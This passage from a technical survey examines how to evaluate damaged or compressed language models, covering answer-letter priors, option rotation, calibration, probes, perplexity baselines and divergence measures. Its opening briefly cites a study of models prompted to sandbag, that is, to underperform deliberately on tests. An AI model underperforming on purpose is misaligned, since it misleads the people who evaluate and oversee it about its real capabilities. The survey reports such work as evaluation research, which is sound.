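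A preference for a letter and a preference for a position both count when detecting a collapse. Rotating the options can't separate a preference for the letter A from one for the first position, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes in a study of models told to underperform, but changing the labels can. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose the first option only 9% to 10% of the time, so its avoidance of that option depended on position. But Zheng and colleagues traced most of the preferences in their models to the letters themselves.

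### Order sensitivity in intact models

Intact models also change their answers when the options move, so a damaged model's flip rate is hard to interpret without the intact model's rate for comparison. Hanna and Feng rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions (20 per subject) and the 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions. The models answered directly, without random sampling.

| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU spread of recall | ARC-Challenge flip rate |
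|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 points | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 points | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 points | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 points | 30.0% |

Some of these flips may not come from the order, since Hanna and Feng warn that models behind a commercial interface can give different answers to the same prompt. Flips also don't have to favour any one letter. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned before answering, its MMLU flip rate stayed at 53%, but the spread of its recall fell from 5.6 to 0.8 points.

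The order may hardly affect larger models on easy tasks. In *Maya a1* (2026), gemma4-31b flipped on at most 2.4% of the items in three small sets, where its accuracy was at least 96.6%.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to order sensitivity. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (2026) compared two random orders on tasks whose labels form a scale. The models made the same choice under both orders on only 58% to 78% of the items, yet average accuracy changed by at most 0.95 points. Answers that became right offset answers that became wrong, and switches from one wrong label to another did not affect the score.

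Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 benchmarks and found that the flip rate falls steeply as accuracy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.95. Answers tended to flip when the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar pattern on MMLU's problem-solving subjects, which were hard for their models. Gemma-7B-Instruct answered 38.9% of these questions correctly in the original order, but only 22.2% correctly in both the original order and a shuffled one.

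An ablation that lowers accuracy usually raises the flip rate, even without a collapse onto one letter. To estimate how much of the change in their 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B came from lost accuracy alone, Khan and colleagues replaced some of the undamaged model's answers with random options until its accuracy matched the damaged model's. This simulation predicted different choices in 69% of pairs of orders and a distance from uniform of 0.06. The damaged model made different choices in 64% of pairs, but its distance from uniform was 0.53. Khan and colleagues call the simulation crude because real errors aren't uniformly random. Still, lost accuracy could explain the flips but not the strong preference for A.

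### Withholding the question

When the evaluator scores the text of each option, the model isn't given the option letters, so rotating the options changes nothing. A damaged model that always chooses the shortest text could have an even prediction distribution and a flip rate of zero.

Severe damage is likely to make a model choose short texts. If the model gives every token the same probability, it always chooses the option with the fewest tokens. If scores are normalised by character count, it chooses the option with the most characters per token. A less damaged model may choose phrases that are common in any context.

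The evaluator can calculate baseline scores for simple answering preferences. On 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges, Ovcharov found that always choosing the shortest option scores 25.3%, choosing the longest scores 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words scores 30.1%. Always answering A scores 28.9%.

A more general test compares the model's choices with and without the question. The evaluator scores the same option texts after the question and again after a neutral cue such as "Answer:", then counts how often the model chooses the same text. If the two choices match on 45% of the questions for the intact model and 97% for the damaged one, the question has almost no influence on the damaged model's choices. The evaluator doesn't have to guess which texts the model prefers. The test also works with letters, where a constant classifier makes the same choice every time.

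Accuracy without the question is harder to interpret, because intact models can do well on the options alone. Ovcharov removed the exam questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options, then gave other models only the lettered options for the remaining 8,128. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, while its letter preferences alone would have given it 25.0%, which suggests that it used the options. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it answered A 92% of the time and this preference alone would have given it 28.7%, so its score is little evidence that it used the options.

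To separate letter preference from content, Ovcharov also took 400 of these items, still without the question, and placed the correct option at each letter in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct option at A is how often it answers A, and likewise for the other letters, so the four accuracies add up to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the correct option at A and 65% with it at D, but its four accuracies added up to 143%, so it still used the content despite a strong position preference.

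Balepur and colleagues gave four models only the options from ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases, and LLaMA-2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the models can recognize the correct HellaSwag endings by their style, because people wrote those and a model wrote the wrong ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) argues that HellaSwag can't validly measure commonsense reasoning if a model can find the answer from the plausibility or grammar of the endings.

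Balepur and colleagues also asked the models to judge each option on its own. On ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they compared the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one ending at a time. Text scoring also considers each ending separately, so a model that prefers natural-sounding endings could score high on HellaSwag without the passage.

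The relevant baseline for a damaged model on HellaSwag is the intact model's accuracy without the passage, measured with the same scoring method. Suppose the intact model scores 80% with the passage and 55% without it, and an ablation lowers its score with the passage to 56%. The damaged model is still 31 points above the 25% expected by chance, but it may no longer use the passage. If it also scores 56% without the passage and chooses the same endings, the passage no longer affects its answers.

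## Why does a damaged model settle on one answer, and is the knowledge gone?

Khan and colleagues' two damaged versions of Qwen3-0.6B both answered A most of the time, but averaging over rotations restored most of the lost accuracy in one and almost none in the other. So a damaged model that collapses onto one letter may have lost the information it needs to answer, or it may still have it but output the letter for another reason.

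### A model with a gain and a prior

A simple model shows how both cases can arise. Suppose a language model scores each option like this and picks the highest:

> score of option k = gain × evidence for k + label prior of k

The gain is how strongly evidence from the question affects the score, and it is 1 in the intact model. The label prior is a fixed preference for a letter, regardless of the question.

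Suppose the priors are 0.0 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.1 for C and −0.2 for D, and the evidence is 2.0 for the correct option and 0 for the others. At a gain of 1, the model answers every question correctly. Even D, which has the lowest prior, scores 1.8 when it is correct, well above B's 0.4. If damage lowers the gain to 0.1, the evidence adds only 0.2 to the correct option's score. When correct, A now scores 0.2, C scores 0.3 and D scores 0.0, all below B's 0.4, so the model answers B every time. If the evaluator subtracts the priors, the correct option scores 0.2 and the others score 0, so every answer is right again.

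With a balanced answer key, accuracy stays at 100% until the gain drops below 0.3, where the model starts to miss the questions whose answer is D. It misses the A questions below 0.2 and the C questions below 0.15, which leaves accuracy at 25%. An ablation that removed half the evidence would therefore not change the score, and the component would seem unimportant.

Subtracting the priors stops working when random noise in the scores is larger than the remaining evidence. In the last row of the table, the gain is 0.01, so the evidence is worth only 0.02, while the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.1.

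| Gain | Noise | Share of B answers | Accuracy | Accuracy without the priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | none | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | about 98% | about 25% | about 30% |

The last two rows resemble Khan and colleagues' 4-bit and 3-bit models.

The gain-and-prior formula is a simplified explanation. A real ablation does more than lower the gain, and it can also change the prior. For example, replacing a component's output with a constant sends the same value to later layers on every question, which may create a new preference for one letter. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the prior on the damaged model.

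### Label priors in intact models

The idea of a label prior comes from research on undamaged models. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 prompts containing a few solved examples and a new input to classify. In one task, SST-2, the model labelled film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". With one prompt, it misclassified many negative reviews because it gave "Positive" a probability above 50%. But positive reviews tended to get even higher probabilities, so raising the threshold from 50% to 68% would have made the model 94% accurate.

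Zhao and colleagues estimated the preference without labelled data by replacing the review with "N/A", which gives the model nothing to judge. In one example, GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets on content-free inputs. They averaged the content-free probabilities over three inputs: "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string.

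With eight examples in the prompt, the smallest GPT-3 tested averaged 54.0% on SST-2 before the correction and 82.0% after it. On RTE, the sentence-pair task on which some BERT runs failed, accuracy rose only from 49.2% to 54.8%. Both original scores looked like guessing, but the correction revealed much information only on SST-2.

Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior from real questions instead. Their method, PriDe, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two factors:

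> probability of a letter ∝ prior of the letter × belief in the option shown there

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is the gain-and-prior model with a gain of 1. PriDe rotates the options and averages each letter's log-probability over the rotations. The beliefs add the same amount to every letter's average, so the differences between the averages come from the priors. In the example above, at a gain of 0.1, the average scores over the four rotations are 0.45 for B and 0.05 for A, which gives the correct difference of 0.4. PriDe estimates the prior this way from a small sample of questions, then divides it out of the model's answers to the rest.

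Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models. With a sample of 5% of the questions, PriDe raised average accuracy by 1.2 points on MMLU, 1.3 on ARC-Challenge and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. When PriDe changed an answer, the model had usually been unsure, and the new answer had typically been its second choice. This fits the gain-and-prior model, in which the prior matters most when the evidence is weak.

Removing a prior can make a model's answers more even without making many more of them correct. Falcon-7B scored 24.7% on MMLU, about chance, and its recall had a spread of 24.2 points. PriDe cut the spread to 4.2 points but raised accuracy only to 27.0%. Averaging over all four rotations of every question raised accuracy to 33.3%. Some of this extra gain may come from cancelling random errors, since Zheng and colleagues compare the averaging to combining the opinions of several experts.

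Later work confirms that models have label priors but finds them harder to estimate than Zhao and colleagues' results suggest. *Batch Calibration* (2023) points out that "N/A" isn't always neutral. If a task asks whether one text follows from another and both contain "N/A", the model may answer yes because the texts match.

*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) tested five intact models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on two-label tasks, varying the words used as labels. Three of the models were diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. All five models worked normally with the labels "strong" and "weak", but with "circle" and "square" they answered "circle" at least 80% of the time in nearly every condition.

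With eight examples in the prompt, 45 combinations of model and label pair collapsed. Guo and Yuan measured how strongly the model preferred one label to the other on each input, then subtracted the average preference over the whole test. Accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45 cases, which is evidence that the knowledge was still there. In the other nine, the corrected scores contained no information about the input. The predictions became balanced in all 45 cases, but this proves little because most sets of numbers split roughly evenly around their own average.

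Contextual calibration rebalanced only 16 of the 45. In the most severe cases, the preference measured on content-free inputs was in the right direction but often too small. The correction never worked when this preference was less than 55% of the average preference on real inputs.

### Evidence from damaged models

Results from intact models show that label priors exist, but not that they dominate a model's answers once it is damaged. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged eight models in seven ways, including adding noise to the weights, removing random layers and pruning. For each task, they measured the intact model's answer margin, the average gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one. In every model, tasks with smaller margins tended to fail earlier, with rank correlations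 of 0.58 to 0.73.

Wang and Bagci suggest that a model keeps answering a question correctly as long as its margin is larger than the noise that the damage adds. In the gain-and-prior model, damage shrinks the evidence instead of adding noise. Both explanations predict that the answers with the smallest margins fail first, so we can't tell from the margins which is right. The difference matters because growing noise destroys information, while a smaller gain leaves it recoverable.

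The errors are better evidence for a prior. Damaged models' yes/no answers drifted towards the more common answer. When the models chose among capital cities, 48% to 62% of their errors were the wrong option that appears most often in a large text collection. Pure noise would have spread the errors evenly over the wrong options, giving each about 33%. Wang and Bagci describe these analyses as exploratory.

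Their results for individual facts show that assuming a single gain for all questions is too simple. A fact's margin in the intact model hardly predicted whether the fact would survive compression, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.13. Its survival under random damage was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71.

### Is the information still in the model's output?

If information about the answer still reaches the output but a prior outweighs it, the failure can be described as a shifted readout rather than lost information. The most direct test is to estimate the damaged model's prior, remove it and measure accuracy again. If accuracy rises well above the constant-answer baselines, the model's scores still contain information about the answers. This correction often improves intact models too, so a fair comparison requires applying it to both.

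If accuracy stays low after correction, the information may be gone or the estimate of the prior may be wrong. In Guo and Yuan's experiment, a researcher who tried only contextual calibration would have concluded that the information was gone in at least 20 cases where subtracting the average restored accuracy. A single correction can also fail if the prior differs between subjects or prompts.

Another test avoids estimating the prior. The evaluator ranks all the questions by the probability the model gives to one label, say B, and checks whether the questions whose correct answer is B are near the top. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen question with the answer B ranks above a randomly chosen question with a different answer. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

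In the example with a gain of 0.1 and no noise, the model always answers B. But a softmax over its scores gives B a probability of 38% when B is correct and about 32% when it isn't, so the AUC is 1. Adding a constant to B's score would raise all these probabilities without changing their order. With a gain of 0.01 and noise, the AUC is only about 0.56.

A high AUC shows that the model's probabilities depend on something related to the answer, but this could be a superficial cue such as the style of the options. A low AUC for one label doesn't rule out information about the others, so the evaluator should compute it for each label. The calculation needs the answer key, and there may be no good substitute. Wang and Bagci found that no signal they could compute without the answer key reliably predicted how much content a damaged model had lost.

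The evaluator can also ask the same questions in another format. Wang and Bagci had models write either the bare answer or the answer twice, separated by a comma. At intermediate levels of damage, 83% of the failed replies in the second format broke the required pattern, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer. When a model failed a question in the second format, it answered it correctly in the plain format 69% of the time. The reverse happened 1% to 4% of the time.

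When a model always answers B, the natural alternative is to score the text of each option instead of its letter. If the model does well compared with the baseline, again the intact model's accuracy without the question, the ablation probably damaged its ability to connect answers with letters. If it fails in both formats, it may still have the information but be unable to use it. The formats also differ in difficulty, and *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pruned models often choose correct answers that they can no longer write themselves.

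### What a probe can show

Information may also survive inside the model without affecting its output. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal vectors as input. The probe would predict the correct letter from the vector at "Answer:". If it succeeds on new questions, that vector contains information about the answer. The usual probe is linear, meaning it predicts from weighted sums of the vector's numbers.

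The evaluator should probe a layer after the disabled component. In earlier layers, the vectors are the same as in the intact model, so a successful probe there shows nothing about the damage. The evaluator should also train the probe on the damaged model's vectors. A probe trained on the intact model might fail only because the ablation has changed how the vectors represent the answer.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, because training the probe creates a new way of reading the vectors. Researchers often test for use by removing the direction that the probe reads and measuring the model's accuracy. They take a large drop to mean that the model needs the information and no drop to mean that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that both conclusions can be wrong, because the information may remain after the direction is removed.

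Suppose a vector stores the same yes/no value twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y). The original probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. If the model, like the original probe, reads the first copy, its accuracy falls even though the information remains. If it reads the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though it depends completely on the information.

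Jiang tested this mostly on small models trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. On the bracket task, removing the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by almost a third, but a newly trained probe did as well as the original. On two other tasks, removing one direction lowered accuracy by less than 5%, which would normally suggest that the models didn't need the information.

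Jiang then removed one direction after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe did better than chance or the procedure reached a limit of 100 directions. On those two tasks, this reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%. The models did depend on information in the removed directions, but the single-direction test had not detected this.

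Even this procedure can't prove that the information is gone. In one run, after Jiang had removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4% on a two-label task, but the model still solved the task. The model may have stored the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read. Researchers also use further training to look for hidden information in models that were trained to forget something.

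## What does the likelihood of fixed text add to a benchmark score?

Teacher-forced likelihood can keep falling after a benchmark score has stopped because the model is guessing, and unlike a probe, it needs no new training for each task. The evaluator runs the intact and damaged models over the same text and compares the probabilities they give to each next token.

### Perplexity and its baselines

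For a text of T tokens, let p_t be the probability of token t given the true tokens before it. The average negative log-likelihood is

> L = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_T) / T

and perplexity is e^L. For example, if a model gives a text's four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.4 and 0.02, L is 1.73 and the perplexity is 5.6.

Perplexity doubles if damage halves all four probabilities, and rises 100-fold if damage divides them by 100. It can keep rising after accuracy has reached its floor because accuracy depends only on which of the four answer options has the highest probability. The damaged model from the first section, which puts almost all its probability on a comma, gives the correct letter, B, a probability of only 0.0001. The negative logarithm of that probability is 9.2, compared with 1.05 for an intact model that gives B 0.35.

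Fixed text also provides more measurements than a benchmark. A thousand questions give a thousand right-or-wrong results, while a thousand paragraphs of 100 tokens give 100,000 probabilities, although those of neighbouring tokens aren't independent.

One baseline for perplexity is the chance level, which equals the vocabulary size, for example 8,192. A model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability has this perplexity on any text.

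A model that knows only how common each token is does better. Suppose a text uses just four tokens, which make up 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of it. Uniform guessing over these four has a perplexity of 4, while using their frequencies as probabilities gives 3.4. In general, if f_v is the frequency of token v in the text, the perplexity of the frequency-only model is

> exp[−(f_1 ln f_1 + f_2 ln f_2 + … + f_V ln f_V)]

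For any given text, there is a lowest perplexity that a model can reach by making the same prediction at every position. A damaged model that scores below this baseline must be using the context. The evaluator has to compute the baseline for each text and tokeniser.

If the damaged model's perplexity is above the frequency-only level, its predictions are worse than those of a model that ignores the context. If the perplexity is above the vocabulary size, even uniform guessing would do better, so the model must be putting a lot of probability on wrong tokens. For example, suppose a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens gives the comma 99% probability at every position and divides the rest equally among the other tokens. If 5% of the text's tokens are commas, the model's perplexity is about 415,000.

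Once perplexity exceeds the vocabulary size, it reflects misplaced confidence more than lost knowledge. If the comma's probability rises from 99% to 99.99%, perplexity increases from 415,000 to about 33 million, although neither version of the model uses the context. A high perplexity also doesn't prove that all information is gone. If the damage only added a fixed bonus to the comma's score at every position, subtracting the bonus would restore the original predictions, just as removing a label prior can restore answers.

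### General text, the correct answer and its margin

An evaluator can also measure two likelihood-based quantities on the benchmark itself. The answer log-likelihood is the log-probability of the correct answer. Wang and Bagci's margin is that log-probability minus the log-probability of the most probable wrong answer. Accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive.

The table shows three ways damage might change the letter probabilities for the earlier question, whose correct answer is B, about the gas that plants absorb.

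| Model | A | B | C | D | Log-likelihood of B | Margin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −1.05 | 1.25 | B |
| All letters less likely | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.002 | −3.35 | 1.25 | B |
| Weaker preference for B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −1.61 | 0.29 | B |
| A overtakes B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −1.20 | −0.06 | A |

In the second row, the correct answer is ten times less likely than in the intact model, but the choice and the margin are the same. The model is less likely to reply with a letter, but its relative preferences among the letters haven't changed. In the third row, the choice is still B, but a little more damage could change it. The last row has the smallest drop in the likelihood of B and the only wrong answer.

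None of these quantities can replace perplexity on general text. If a component only helped the model match answers to their letters, removing it would lower the margins but hardly change the perplexity of Wikipedia articles. Removing a component that helped with spelling or punctuation would raise perplexity without affecting many answers.

Answer log-likelihood also distinguishes collapses that look identical in the prediction distribution. Suppose two damaged models always answer A on a four-option benchmark with a balanced key, so both score 25%. The first gives A a probability of 97% and each other letter 1%, so it is confidently wrong on most questions and its average log-likelihood is −3.46. The second is nearly undecided, giving A 28% and the others 24% each, and its average is −1.39, almost the same as for a model that gives every letter 25%.

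*Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* (2026) seems to contain a real case. It tests models after pruning and after quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. Every question has six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above". For each question, the evaluator forms a set of the options that are plausible according to the model's scores, using a threshold calibrated on other questions so that the sets contain the correct answer about 90% of the time. The sets are larger when the model is more uncertain.

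A pruned Llama2-7B and a pruned Qwen3-8B had the same accuracies on all five tasks: 25.0%, 25.5%, 23.5%, 25.7% and 26.4%. Both models probably answered every question with the same letter, though the accuracies alone don't show what they answered. Chance with six options is 16.7%, so both models appear to score above chance. This is probably only because the two added options are never correct, so always giving the same one of the other four letters is right about a quarter of the time.

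The average set size was about 5.74 for Llama2-7B and 1.00 for Qwen3-8B. Llama2-7B seems to have spread its probability over nearly all the options. A set of one option normally indicates high confidence, but Qwen3-8B's sets contained the correct answer only 12% to 13% of the time, instead of the intended 90%, and *Does Compression Preserve Uncertainty?* marks its average result as degenerate. So the uncertainty measure showed a difference between the models that accuracy didn't, but its result for Qwen3-8B wasn't valid.

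Set size can also barely change when accuracy falls sharply. After the pruning method Wanda removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, accuracy on the MMLU questions fell from 62.9% to 46.0%, while the average set grew only from 2.98 to 3.09 options.

### When likelihood and exact answers agree

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) compared likelihood with exact answers in a small language model they built to study communication between modules. Its modules exchange information only through a shared channel, the workspace. One module reads who holds each object and another reads where each person is, so answering a question such as "Where is the football?" requires both.

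The four main models answered 98% of these two-step questions correctly. When He and Wu set everything the modules received from the workspace to zero, accuracy fell to between 21% and 27%. An ideal predictor with access only to the answering module's memory would have scored 46% to 53%. The damaged models did worse than the loss of information alone can explain, so the drop overstates how much the task needs the workspace.

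He and Wu tested what information the workspace carries by replacing one module's message with its message from another input. Suppose the model must give the football's location. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The answer will be "room" if the new message has no effect on the answering module, "kitchen" if the module merely passes on the other input's answer, and "hospital" if the module uses the message to identify Bill as the holder and looks up his location in its own memory. The main models gave this third kind of answer in 97% of cases.

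He and Wu checked whether the result depended on the measure, using four models trained on less data. They ran two versions of the message replacement, each on two kinds of test, in eight runs. Exact match and the teacher-forced log-probability of the whole answer led to the same conclusion in all 32 comparisons. These comparisons covered message replacements, not ablations.

The ablation results were more mixed. Both measures showed a loss on two-step questions when the ablation covered the whole answer, whether the replacement value was zero, an average or a message from another input. When He and Wu applied mean ablation only at the first answer token, the models became less confident but their answers didn't change, and the loss on two-step questions appeared in only 3 of 8 runs. Likelihood can therefore detect an effect too small to change the answer, but the conclusion it supports may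 depend on which tokens the ablation covers.

As with backup heads, an ablation can also understate a component's role. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the modules. With the workspace set to zero, the models gave only 22 and 6 fewer correct answers out of 512, but both had been using it. Replacing a message produced 76 and 134 answers that combined the new message with the answering module's memory, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of matching size.

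### Answers that change while the averages stay the same

An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with their originals question by question and counted flips, which are answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the rotation test, a flip instead means that one model changes its choice when the options move.

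Across six quantisation methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the count of changed answers on MMLU by 43%.

Gains and losses in correct answers can balance even though a wrong answer has only one correct option to move to. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's two leading options. On MMLU, Llama2-70B's average gap was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so small disturbances changed wrong answers more often. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. If damage changes 5% of the right answers, the model loses 25. If the damage also changes 15% of the wrong answers and a third of these become right, the model gains 25. Accuracy stays at 50%, although 50 answers have switched between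 right and wrong.

In a test close to an ablation, Dutta and colleagues removed more and more of Llama2-13B's last layers. MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, but the number of flips rose almost linearly. The layers therefore affected the answers even while accuracy was nearly constant. This doesn't show that they did something useful, because noise also changes answers when two options are nearly tied. Comparing the flips with those from a matched random control would help distinguish a useful contribution from noise.

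Perplexity has the same weakness, because a higher probability for one token can offset a lower probability for another. When Dutta and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of individual Wikipedia tokens before and after quantisation, the differences looked like symmetric noise. Such noise leaves the average log-probability, and therefore perplexity, unchanged. They consider adding noise a good analogy for compression, but don't claim it is exactly what compression does.

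They recommend measuring divergence from the intact model as well. At each position, let P_v be the intact model's probability for token v and Q_v the damaged model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

> KL = P_1 ln(P_1/Q_1) + P_2 ln(P_2/Q_2) + … + P_V ln(P_V/Q_V)

KL divergence is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the intact model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the damaged model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token is the true one, its likelihood hasn't changed, but the KL divergence is 0.04. On MMLU, KL divergence and answer flips had a rank correlation of 0.98. Both measure how much the damaged model differs from the intact one, but neither shows by itself whether the damaged model is worse.

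### Rare tokens that carry the facts

Perplexity gives every token equal weight, although a few tokens may contain most of the information a reader wants. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, ten of which are names or dates that the model must recall. The intact model has a perplexity of 8 on this text and gives each of those ten tokens a probability of 0.5. If an ablation lowers those probabilities to 0.005 and changes nothing else, perplexity rises only to about 8.4. Raising the probability of each of the other 990 tokens by less than 5% would cancel this rise.

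Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, found a similar pattern in pruned models. They assembled LLM-KICK, a set of existing tests that require knowledge, reasoning or the use of supplied text, and applied it to compressed versions of the Vicuna chatbot. Perplexity did not change significantly until pruning had removed about 45% to 60% of the weights. On FreebaseQA, where the model has to produce a fact itself, every pruning method lost more than 5% of the original performance once it had removed 30% to 35% of the weights. The damaged models still wrote fluent text, but got facts wrong.

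Performance fell less abruptly on MMLU. Jaiswal and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format, because selecting an answer is easier than producing one. Even with at least half their weights removed, the pruned models remained good at summarising and at finding answers in supplied documents. Pruning therefore seems to have damaged their recall of facts more than their ability to use information in the prompt. An evaluator can test the two separately in an ablation by asking the same factual questions with and without a document that contains the answers.

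An evaluator can reduce the averaging problem by reporting likelihood separately for names, numbers and other tokens that matter for the task. These scores still don't show how well the model continues after its own errors, because teacher forcing conditions each prediction on the reference text.

### What survives compression in the 2026 benchmarks

Newer results seem to contradict LLM-KICK. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets and concluded that factual knowledge survives better than reasoning, performance in other languages or instruction following. After Wanda removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5%.

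The difference comes partly from how the two studies measure knowledge. von Rad and colleagues use multiple-choice tests and divide the compressed model's accuracy by the original's, which counts points from guessing as retained knowledge. On MMLU, the pruned model scored 40.6%, or 66% of the original's 61.4%. Always answering D scores about 27%, and after subtracting this from both scores, the pruned model keeps only 40% of the original's lead over that constant answer. A more regular form of pruning, which removes two of every four weights, reduced the model's score to 27.6%, which is still 45% of the original score but barely above always answering D.

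The reasoning score has the same problem. It averages the ratios for two mathematics tests (one of them GSM8K) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The model pruned by half kept about 25% of its score on each mathematics test and 70% on GPQA-Diamond, where its accuracy of 23.3% was below the 25% expected from guessing. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format explains the apparent robustness there. The figures support a severe loss of mathematical reasoning, but the comparison with knowledge would be fairer if reasoning and knowledge were tested in the same answer format.

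Von Rad and colleagues tested whether the pattern depended on which part of Llama-3.1-8B they damaged by pruning only attention, only the feed-forward blocks, or only the first or second half of the layers, removing 9.6% of the model's weights each time. The model kept 93% to 97% of its knowledge score but only 10% to 21% of its reasoning score. Surprisingly, reasoning fell further than after pruning half the weights throughout the model, which is a reason for caution about these figures. But if the same pattern appears wherever the damage occurs, a lower reasoning score after one ablation is weak evidence that the disabled component specialises in reasoning.

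Quantisation usually did less harm than pruning, and *ACE-Compression* (2026) also reports clearer losses in pruned models. A compressed model that keeps its performance may still have changed in other ways. Across 17 combinations of method and model, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.04 between retained performance and retained safety, which includes refusing harmful requests. The correlations with fairness and privacy were 0.36 and 0.33, and neither was statistically significant.

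## What does free generation show that the other two measures miss?

Multiple choice gives the model the correct answer as one of the options, and teacher forcing gives it the correct text before each token. In free generation the model gets neither, so it has to find the answer, continue from its own mistakes and stop at the right point. An ablation can damage any of these abilities with little effect on the other two measures.

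### How errors compound

Suppose a model makes an error at each token with probability e, and a single error spoils the answer. If the errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens contains none is

> (1 − e)^n

If a model gets 1% of tokens wrong, a 200-token answer is free of errors only about 13% of the time. If it gets 0.1% wrong, the answer is free of errors about 82% of the time. An ablation that raised the error rate from 0.1% to 1% would therefore introduce errors into most 200-token answers, but it would lower the accuracy of one-token answers only from 99.9% to 99%.

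The formula assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, whatever the model has already written. Real models can do better than this predicts, because many tokens have harmless alternatives and a model can correct a slip later in its answer. They can also do worse, because an error changes the text on which all later predictions depend, which can make further errors more likely.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, measured this kind of dependence in pruned reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. They gave each model the beginning of a correct solution, let it continue, and labelled a new paragraph as repetitive if it shared much of its wording with an earlier one. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 60% of its layer weights removed, 32.7% of paragraphs after a repetitive paragraph were also repetitive, compared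 with 6.4% of paragraphs after a normal one.

In the long run, these two rates would make about 8.7% of paragraphs repetitive. If each paragraph independently had that chance of being repetitive, 16% of continuations would reach 20 paragraphs without any repetition. With the measured rates, 27% would. Because repetitive paragraphs cluster, more continuations avoid repetition than the independence assumption predicts, but the rest contain more of it.

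### Why a small internal change can alter the text

Pruned models often keep their multiple-choice scores but fail when they have to generate text. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight feed-forward blocks from Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell only from 62.1% to 59.1%, but its accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 48.4% to zero. Removing eight attention layers instead left MMLU accuracy at 62.0% and lowered GSM8K accuracy to 36.2%.

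To explain the difference, He et al. followed the damage through the last steps of the computation. The model multiplies its final vector by a matrix to give every token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. They replaced one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct at a time with its pruned version, kept the text the same, and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The internal vectors and the logits hardly changed, except at the first and last layers, while the probabilities often changed a lot.

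For small changes, they derive an approximation:

> KL divergence ≈ (variance of the changes in the logits) / (2T²)

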